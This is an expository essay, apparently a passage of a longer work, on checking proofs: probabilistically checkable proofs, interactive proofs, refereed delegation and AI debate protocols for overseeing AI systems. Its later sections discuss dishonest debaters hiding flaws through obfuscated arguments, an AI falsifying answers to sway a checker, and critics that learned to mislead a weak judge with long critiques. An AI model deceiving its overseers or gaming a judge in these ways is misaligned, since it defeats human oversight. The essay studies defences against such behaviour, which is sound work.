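The February round of First Proof let anyone try any AI system on its ten problems. The second round was more controlled. According to Nature, ten researchers each supplied a question they had answered in their own work but not yet published, so the systems could not have learned the solutions. Four systems attempted the ten problems.

According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two or three referees reviewed each question without knowing which system had written which solution. They graded each solution as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. For the two middle grades, they also recorded whether the problem was a mathematical mistake or inadequate citation. This distinction affects how long checking takes, since a referee may have to search the literature to justify a correct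 step that lacks a citation.

Tao reports that four systems between them produced at least one solution in the top two grades for seven of the ten problems. The attempts typically cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem in computing. Each attempt also needed several expert readers, whose time is harder to get than computing.

Hiding the names of the systems kept referees from favouring a particular company, but they still knew a machine had written the solutions. Weber's interviews suggest this could matter. A referee who gives machines the same benefit of the doubt as a colleague will work to fill a gap, while one who treats them like weak students will mark it as an error. First Proof also had an advantage over the refereeing of open problems, because at least one person already knew a correct answer to each question.

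The referees judged exposition as well as correctness. Tao thinks AI systems will get better at exposition, but this may not bring back the signs of difficulty that human authors leave in their proofs. Polishing can remove those signs along with the typos and poor organisation that only waste the reader's time.

Tao's example of a helpfully rough text is a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling with such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. One exceptional reader's experience is weak evidence, and it concerns learning rather than checking. But the e-Proofs result is consistent with it, since students who got more help put in less effort and remembered less.

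Readers may also spend their time on the wrong parts of a proof, which is the more serious problem for checking. The mathematicians Weber studied accepted most assertions at once, so they must have had some quick sense of which ones deserved a closer look. If that sense depends partly on how a passage is written, polishing every passage equally will make it less reliable. A writer can avoid this by stating which step is hard or new and justifying it in full.

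Tao also finds that AI-written papers often fail to explain how a result relates to earlier work, or to give an overview that helps readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. Other mathematicians can supply these things later, if experts are willing to do the work. Alon and colleagues did so for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, writing a short version for human readers. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

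## Proofs that can be checked by sampling

Expert readers are scarce, but having them check only a sample of the steps works badly for an ordinary proof. If a 100-step proof has one wrong step, a reader who checks 10 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and must check 95 for a 95% chance. If a 1,000-step proof has one wrong step, the reader must check 100 steps for a 10% chance.

Sampling works well when there are many errors to find. Computer scientists showed in the early 1990s that proofs can be written in a form in which any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least half of all possible tests. Ten independent tests would then catch a false claim more than 99.9% of the time, however long the proof was, because the probability that all ten pass is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, describe this as a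 format in which any attempted proof of a false statement is "evidently wrong".

### How an encoding spreads an error

The original constructions turn a proof into a table of values of a polynomial. As a small example, suppose the message is the two numbers 3 and 5, and arithmetic is modulo 7, so only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts. The only straight line with the value 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1 is 3 + 2x. The writer sends the line's values at all seven points. If the 5 in the message becomes a 6, the line becomes 3 + 3x.

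| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2x (message 3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 + 3x (message 3, 6) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The messages differ in one number, but the tables differ in six of seven places because two different lines meet at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so two different cubics modulo 101 differ on at least 98 of the 101 points.

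A real proof has far more than two symbols, so a polynomial in one variable is of little use for sampling. A polynomial through a million points can have degree 999,999, and any million entries fit some polynomial of that degree, so a checker would have to read more than a million entries to detect an error. The writer can instead arrange the million numbers in a six-dimensional grid with 10 positions along each side and fit them with a polynomial in six variables, with degree at most 9 in each. Along any straight line through the grid, this polynomial has degree at most 54, so a checker can look for inconsistencies by reading 56 entries on one line.

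A lemma of J. T. Schwartz extends the rule about agreement to several variables. If each coordinate can take 101 values, two different polynomials of total degree 54 agree on at most 54/101 of the entries, so they differ on at least 46%. But encoding a million numbers now takes a table of 101⁶ entries, about a trillion. For very long proofs, a better choice of grid keeps this growth much smaller.

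### A test that reads three entries

The checker can't assume that the table contains a polynomial's values, since a dishonest writer could fill it with anything. The simplest test for this is the one Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised for linear functions. *Linearity Testing* (Minton and Moshkovitz, 2010) works through it in full.

The table gives a value f(x), either 0 or 1, for every string x of n bits. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where all addition is modulo 2 and strings add bit by bit. Equivalently, f(x) is the sum of a fixed subset of the bits of x. To test the table, the checker picks x and y at random, looks up f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks the equation. Each test uses 2n random bits and reads three entries. Two entries would not be enough, because in some tables that are far from linear, any two entries are consistent with a linear function.

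Here is the table for three-bit strings when f adds the first and third bits, with a second version in which the last entry is wrong.

| x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Altered table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correct table always passes. The altered table fails for 18 of the 64 possible pairs, or 28%, so ten tests catch it about 96% of the time.

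In a large table, however, a single wrong entry is hard to detect. With 20-bit strings, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and one wrong entry causes only about three tests in a million to fail. No other test that reads so few entries could reliably do better, because detecting the wrong entry requires reading it. The guarantee therefore applies to tables that are far from linear. If f differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of the entries, each test fails with probability at least δ. When that share is at least 10%, at least one of 44 tests will fail about 99% of the time. Those 44 tests read 132 entries in total, regardless of the table's size.

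Minton and Moshkovitz prove a slightly weaker bound, min(2/9, δ/2), by majority vote. For any x, each string y gives one vote, f(y) + f(x + y), for what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes, and let p be the probability that a random test fails.

1. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half the choices of y make the test fail. So f and g differ on at most a share 2p of the entries.
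2. If p is below 2/9, two random votes on the same x agree more than 5/9 of the time, which is possible only if the winner has more than two-thirds of the votes.
3. Take any x and y and pick z at random. Each of the equations g(x) = f(z) + f(x + z), g(y) = f(z) + f(y + z) and g(x + y) = f(x + z) + f(y + z) fails less than a third of the time, so at least one z satisfies all three. Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), so g is linear.

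Either the test fails at least 2/9 of the time, then, or f is close to the linear function g.

The same votes let the checker work around scattered errors. In the altered table, six of the eight votes on f(111) give the correct value, 0. A checker who needs f(x) can pick a random y and compute f(y) + f(x + y) instead of trusting the table's entry for x.

Encoding a message as a linear function is wasteful, since 20 bits become more than a million. Full-scale constructions use higher-degree polynomials and a more complicated version of the test.

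### What the PCP theorem guarantees

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a proof in a format designed for random tests. The PCP theorem covers every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which each "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One question in the class is whether a formal statement has a formal proof below a given length. Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, gives the theorem in this form. For every problem in NP there is a verifier that, on a question of length n,

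- uses at most O(log n) random bits, meaning at most a constant times log n;
- reads O(1) bits of the proof, meaning a fixed number that doesn't depend on n;
- always accepts a suitable proof if the answer is "yes";
- accepts with probability at most 1/2 if the answer is "no", whatever the writer supplies as a proof.

The limit on random bits also limits the length of the proof. With c·log₂ n random bits, there are nᶜ possible outcomes. If the verifier reads q positions for each outcome, at most q·nᶜ bits of the proof can affect its decision, which is polynomial in n.

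The error bound of 1/2 applies to every false claim and every attempted proof of it, even if the writer knows exactly how the verifier works, as long as the writer can't know its random bits in advance.

A fixed number of bits can still be large. Radhakrishnan and Sudan put the original figure at around a million bits for an error of 1/2. Johan Håstad later reduced it to three bits, with an error only slightly above 1/2. *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* explains that a verifier that reads q bits must have an error of at least 1/2^q unless P = NP, roughly because random bits will pass any passable test at least that often. Three bits therefore can't bring the error below 1/8, but the best constructions come fairly close to the limit. One has an error of at most 2^√(2q)/2^q, which for 50 bits is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

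### Checking very long computations

Part of the original motivation was proofs too long for any one person to check. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) cite the four colour theorem, whose proof needed a long computer calculation, and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof was thought to fill 15,000 pages. They showed that a computer can convert any formal proof of length N into a "transparent" proof of length about N^(1+ε), for any ε above zero. The time to check a transparent proof grows only as a power of log N. Even if N were the number of particles in the visible universe, log N would be under 300.

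A smaller ε makes the encoded proof shorter but increases the checking time. For a formal proof of a billion symbols, ignoring constant factors, the encoded proof is about 8 times as long as the original when ε = 0.1 and about 32,000 times as long when ε = 0.5. The checking time is a power of log N, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε.

The conversion first writes the proof check as a record of a computation, arranged so that any mistake makes two neighbouring entries clash. It then extends the record to a low-degree polynomial and expresses "no entries clash" as a claim that a sum with a huge number of terms equals zero. The checker verifies the sum with the sum-check protocol, a method from the theory of interactive proofs.

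The theorem's statement needs an encoding too. A checker who reads only a few bits of an unencoded statement could easily miss the difference between "8 divides n² − 1" and "9 divides n² − 1", and would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Babai and colleagues point out that a self-contained formal statement can be long, because it must include all the definitions and axioms it relies on.

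"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time" (1991) describes one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" that run unreliable software on untested hardware. Only the small checking program would have to be trustworthy.

### Dinur's proof and shorter encodings

Dinur's proof of the PCP theorem uses networks instead of a single large algebraic encoding. Suppose the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If this is impossible, every colouring breaks the rule on at least one link, but perhaps on only one in a thousand. A checker who samples a few links will then probably miss the fault, just as a reader who samples a few steps of an argument will probably miss a single error.

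Dinur transforms the network in repeated rounds, each with three parts. If the network has a valid colouring, the new network also has a solution. If it doesn't, each round doubles the smallest possible share of broken constraints, up to a fixed ceiling.

1. *Preprocessing* adds extra links that carry no constraint, so that the network is well connected.
2. *Powering* makes each point state a colour for every point within a certain number of links. The new constraints compare the statements of points at opposite ends of a walk through the network. One broken link can now cause trouble for many of the walks that cross it.
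3. *Composition* replaces these long statements with short ones, by attaching a small checkable proof to each constraint.

Preprocessing and composition each reduce the share of broken constraints by a constant factor, but walks of t links multiply it by roughly √t, so a round can still double the share if t is large enough. Nine doublings would raise a share of 0.1% above 50% if the ceiling were that high. If the ceiling is lower, the checker can repeat the test. Each round makes the network larger by a constant factor, and the number of rounds grows only as log n, so the final size is polynomial in n.

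Dinur also applied the same step to an earlier construction and obtained PCPs of length n times a power of log n that need only a constant number of queries. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, kept roughly this length and reduced the error to any constant above zero with only two queries. This is consistent with the limit of 1/2^q because each query reads a symbol that can be much larger than a bit. *A Simple Sub-Polynomial Degree Coboundary Expander* (2026) gives a more elementary construction with low error.

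### What cheap checking costs

These methods need a fully formal claim, which most arguments don't have. Someone must also produce an encoding that is longer than the original proof and must not change once the tests begin. Otherwise, a program that answered the checker's questions one at a time could adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Babai and colleagues suggest catching this by asking a separate copy of the program one of the same questions.

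The writer can commit to the whole encoding with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that makes later changes detectable, and then reveal only the entries the checker asks for. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* uses this approach to show that every computation can have a short certificate of its correctness. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes the writer lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

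Programmers have since built certificates of this kind for proofs in Lean. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) made the first, which covers part of the language. In *microLean and macroLean* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues ran an existing Lean checker inside a general system for certifying computations. The table gives their results for the theorem that n + m = m + n.

| Method | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
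|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the Lean proof directly | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| Certificate, without hiding the proof | 120 seconds | 135 ms | 5.62 MB |
| Certificate that also hides the proof | 957 seconds | 276 ms | 4.05 KB |

For a theorem this simple, checking the smallest certificate took about 100 times as long as checking the proof. The certificate's size and checking time were almost the same for all three theorems that Wang and colleagues tried, so for a long enough proof, the certificate should be faster to check. Producing one would be very slow, though, and they conclude that the main benefit for now is secrecy.

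The checker also has to trust the theorem behind the method and the software that implements it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the software was flawed. Google had published a certificate showing that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. The security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid certificate for an even faster algorithm that it didn't have. The security theorems also have long and intricate proofs, and Lean's *ArkLib* is a project to check them by machine.

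A checker who samples a proof mainly gives up understanding. A schoolchild could look up three bits of an encoded proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and do the arithmetic, but would learn nothing about why the hypothesis is true. A failed test also doesn't show where the argument went wrong, because the encoding has spread the error across the table. Sampling does only the first of the three jobs called checking, which is deciding whether to accept the conclusion.

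### What carries over to prose

Some ordinary mathematical writing already allows this kind of test. An algebraic identity is often a claim that two polynomials are equal, so the rule about agreement applies directly. If a writer expands (2k + 1)² − 1 as 4k² + 2k, the two sides differ by 2k, and any value of k except 0 reveals the error. If the two sides of an identity agree at a few random values, that is very strong evidence that it is correct. Checking a few values of n gives much weaker evidence for the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which is false, because primality isn't a low-degree polynomial condition.

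A writer can also add redundancy by deriving a result in two ways or comparing it with a quantity already known from elsewhere. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of mathematics done with an AI system, recommends such comparisons because the system's mistakes looked just like its correct work. The episodes that set the project back the most were those in which a check was delayed.

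That project also illustrates a difference between prose and encoded proofs. An incorrect intermediate result spread unnoticed into later work, and the contradiction appeared far from its cause. Local tests can't detect this kind of spread in prose. If 50 later steps correctly use a false lemma, a checker who judges each step against its premises will find one bad step and 50 good ones. In an encoded proof, the same false claim would make a large share of the tests fail.

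Errors in prose may also cluster. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) notes that mistakes in a model's reasoning depend on one another and can collect near the beginning or the end. Suppose a ten-page argument contains ten errors and a reader checks one page at random. That page is certain to contain an error if there is one on every page, but the chance is 10% if all ten are on the same page.

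Repeated tests of an encoded proof are independent because the checker picks new random bits each time. Readers of prose have to use different checkers to get independence. *Theoria* (2026) compares a step-by-step checker with two models that judged whole solutions. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. This is encouraging, though someone still has to decide which checker to believe when they disagree.

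Prose has no known counterpart to the encoding. Different polynomials must differ almost everywhere, but two contracts can differ by a single "not" and mean opposite things. Adding more text doesn't fix this, because a writer can repeat a false claim consistently, so nobody can guarantee an error rate for a reader who samples prose by a writer who wants to deceive.

### Attempts with language models

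The most practical attempt, *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), tests equations while a model is still reasoning. A program picks out each completed equation, evaluates both sides at sampled values and compares the results. If the results differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after that step, adds a note that the line is wrong and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 22–25 milliseconds and needs no second model. The researchers tested the method on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times per model.

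| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers in which the program could detect an error, and hardly changed among the rest. The program checks each equation without using the problem or the earlier steps, so it can't detect a mistake in a sentence, a misread question or a correct calculation from a false premise. Running it more often wouldn't help.

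Other systems certify the computation that produced a text. *ZKTorch* (2025) turns a run of a machine-learning model into a short certificate. *Sable* (2026) does something similar for language models, so that a verifier can confirm that a model with the stated weights produced the stated output. The certificate covers only how the output was produced, so a false proof written by the model can still have a valid certificate.

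Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, come closer to checking content, though their results are theorems, not experiments. They consider a computation that asks a person many questions, such as whether each passage of a document is acceptable, and combines the answers into a verdict. The computation is ε-robust if the verdict stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. An AI system commits to all the questions and answers and proves that the verdict follows from them. The checker then asks a real person a random sample of the questions.

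Up to a constant factor, 1/ε questions are enough. If ε is 5%, a system must falsify more than 5% of the answers to change the verdict, and a checker that asks 59 random questions will catch it at least 95% of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. But if the verdict depends on every answer, the checker has to ask about nearly all of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a proof that no method of this kind can avoid asking that many questions in general.

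Their opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, seems to be one of these difficult cases, since a single bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote among several people. This helps with honest mistakes but does much less against a dishonest system. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one, giving 5,000 answers. The system can hide one bad passage by falsifying three of the five answers about it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three, the checker would have to repeat more than 3,000 questions, which is more work than having one person read the whole contract.

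Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a method that needs only one question and no robustness, but it works only if the source of answers behaves like a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into that form, but nobody has shown how to do the same for human judgement.

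## Checking by question and challenge

A reader who can ask questions has an advantage over one who can only sample a finished text, because the writer has to answer each question without knowing the next. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class". A lecturer only has to answer the questions the class asks, rather than answer every possible question in advance as the author of a book must.

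### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a checker who has limited time and can toss coins. An honest prover can almost always convince the checker of a true statement, and any prover has at most a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

One of the 1985 examples concerns squares in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, the squares of the numbers 1 to 6 are 1, 2 and 4, so 3 is not a square. To test a prover who claims this, the checker secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin, then sends r² for heads or 3r² for tails. The prover has to say how the coin landed. This is easy if the claim is true, because r² is always 1, 2 or 4 and 3r² is always 3, 5 or 6. If the prover made the same claim about 2, which is a square, r² and 2r² would each be 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the prover could only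 guess. The chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. If the modulus is hundreds of digits long, the checker may have no practical way to settle the question alone, but the test works the same way.

This test fails if the prover can see the coin. László Babai independently proposed a version of interactive proofs, the Arthur–Merlin game, in which the prover sees every toss. Such a proof can still work if the prover must answer before the next toss.

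### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol*, which Babai and colleagues used for their transparent proofs, works in this open setting. It lets a checker confirm the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of inputs while calculating only one value of the polynomial. For example, let g(x, y) = xy + x + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 97, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 7.

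1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable X, and sends the result, 3X + 2.
2. The checker confirms that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, 2 + 5 = 7. The checker then picks a random value, say X = 5, which gives 17.
3. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 17, and sends 5Y + 6.
4. The checker confirms that 6 + 11 = 17 and picks another random value, say Y = 10, which gives 56.
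5. The checker calculates g(5, 10) = 50 + 5 + 1 = 56 and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 8. Sending 3X + 2 would fail at once, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 4X + 2, whose values 2 and 6 add up to 8. The two lines agree only at X = 0. If the checker picks X = 5, the prover has to defend the value 22 instead of the true 17, and needs another false line, such as 6Y + 8. At Y = 10 this gives 68, but g(5, 10) is 56, so the checker rejects the claim. The checker accepts the false claim only if it picks the one value at which a false line agrees with the true one. The chance of this is 1 in 97 in each round, or at most 2/97 (about 2%) overall.

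The checker saves nothing with two variables, but with 20 variables the sum has 1,048,576 terms and the protocol has only 20 rounds. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general limit on the error as the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the modulus. For 20 variables of degree 1, this is about 21% modulo 97 but only 0.002% modulo 1,000,003.

The sum-check protocol assumes exact arithmetic, but most scientific and machine-learning software rounds its results. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the protocol to claims that a sum is approximately right. In their version, the checker is more likely to catch a large error than a small one.

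### Handing a computation to someone else

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full written justification would have to cover every possible reply by the opponent and could be exponentially long, but a short exchange of messages can convince a checker.

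The prover may need exponential time, however, so the theorem is of little use to someone who wants to hand a routine computation to an untrusted server. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a protocol, first published in 2008, in which the server's work is only polynomial in the size of the original computation. The protocol works backwards from the output, using sum-check to turn a claim about one layer of the computation into a claim about the layer before it. The guarantee holds even if the server has unlimited computing power. One possible use is in volunteer searches for very large primes, where a volunteer could falsely report that a range contains none.

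The checker's time is roughly the length of the input multiplied by a polynomial in the number of layers. If most of a million operations can run in parallel, so that they fit into 20 layers, the checker saves a lot of time. If each operation needs the result of the one before, there are a million layers and the checker saves no time. The computation also needs a regular structure, so that the checker can work from a short description of it.

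### Two provers and a referee

A long sequential computation is easier to check if two servers run it and disagree. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013), a client gives the same job to several servers. The client doesn't take a vote, so it gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, however many others are dishonest.

Suppose a program starts with 1 and then, eight times, doubles the number and adds 1. Server A reports 511 and server B reports 503. A referee can find the source of the disagreement with three questions.

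| Question | Server A | Server B | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the value after step 4? | 31 | 31 | 5 to 8 |
| What was the value after step 6? | 127 | 125 | 5 and 6 |
| What was the value after step 5? | 63 | 63 | 6 |

The referee doubles 63, adds 1, gets 127 and rules for server A. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so 20 questions are enough for 1,048,576 steps, and the referee still carries out only one step.

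The parties have to agree on the program, the input and the definition of a step before the dispute starts. The program also has to be deterministic, because two honest servers could get different results from a program that uses fresh random numbers or the time of day.

The servers must also be unable to change their claims partway through. A real computer's state can fill gigabytes, so each server sends a hash of it, usually the top hash of a *Merkle tree*. To build the tree, the server hashes every word of memory, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. If the memory has about a million words, 20 other hashes are enough to confirm the value of any one word. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how a referee can then check a step using only the words that the step reads or writes. This is secure only if nobody can find two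 different states with the same hash.

If anyone can join the dispute, a dishonest participant could post the right answer and then lose on purpose. *Dave* (2024), a design for settling disputes on a blockchain, prevents this with another of Nehab and Teixeira's ideas. Each participant commits at the start to the hash of every intermediate state, and must then prove that each later answer matches the commitment.

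Canetti and colleagues' prototype, Quin, worked with ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

### Debates with a human judge

A referee can't recalculate whether a contract clause is fair, and methods that use a single prover generally don't help either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that both IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem become false when a computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

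Adding an opponent avoids this problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function's steps, and the second disputes a step that uses a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

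The original theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have been able to win only by searching every possible answer, which no real system can do. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras remove this assumption for the honest side. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements is constant, so a judge would see the same number of sentences from a ten-page contract as from a thousand-page one. But the debaters must be able to predict what human judges would say, and they must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check with enough time.

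In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other points to a result that doesn't follow from its inputs. For 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the location of the disputed operation and three give its output and two inputs. This replaces 20 rounds of halving the disputed section with one very long message and one short reply. If an answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits in any debate.

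Arguments in prose also need something like the servers' commitments, because a debater can make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of the AI system when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

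Halving works because an honest server has run the whole program and knows the right value at every step. A debater may know far less about an argument the opponent made up.

Suppose the question is whether a number with 617 digits is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal any factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors in half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one half does, but neither debater can tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. If only one half contains a factor at each stage and the honest debater guesses, the chance of choosing the correct half 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

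Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They don't think the example about primes would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, in which it seemed possible to build such an argument for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes it's true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this until the argument contains several substantial false assumptions and nobody knows which they are.

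An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one side says a long argument is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and the other says it must contain one. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it isn't. Honest arguments about the physics questions were also long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that had about 30 claims each when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to rule for the honest side.

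They conclude that debate can be trusted only when checking steps at random would also work, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Sampling ordinary prose has the same limit. The exception would be a type of argument whose flaws debaters can reliably find.

### Estimating instead of locating

*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 reply to this problem, gives the second debater an easier job. The prover still divides a claim into subclaims, but the second debater, now an estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover divides that subclaim, and a person judges the last round. The prover scores points for getting the direction of an error right, in proportion to its size.

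Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gets very little reward, although the estimator never finds the flaw.

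But the estimator could give the same estimates for a correct argument with ten true subclaims. Each estimate would be only 10 points too low, but together they would imply that the conclusion is false. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest prover will win only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because changing one at random gives each a 10% chance of being changed and always changes the conclusion.

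Evidence is more stable when many pieces of it support the same conclusion. If 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, about 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 50 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

An honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a prover who often gives wrong answers from scoring as high, even if the arguments are unstable. When the protocol makes a mistake, it therefore tends to reject correct but unstable arguments rather than accept false ones.

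Most mathematical proofs are delicate in this sense, because one false step can invalidate the conclusion. Splitting a proof of 1,048,576 steps in half 20 times gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so the guaranteed score is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. Under the theorem's bound, an estimator precise enough to preserve such a small score could need far more computation than checking every step. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, which rules out considering all 300 drug studies at once.

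The first version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Experiments with human and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Its 507 judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

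Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. Guessing would score 50% and could easily produce that result. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The best result for people, 65.3%, came from a weighted combination of several judges' votes. Results with AI judges were mixed. When no attempt was made to give the models mistaken beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

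*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with hearing only from the solver, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit.

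Critics can also learn to mislead the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. With limits of up to 150 words, debate training peaked at 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The judge also stayed reliable for longer with debate. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

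In all three studies, the judge read a short exchange in full, and nobody narrowed the dispute to a single step. The results therefore show how much a critic helps, but they give little evidence about the much larger savings in checking effort that the theorems predict.

### Expanding only the disputed step

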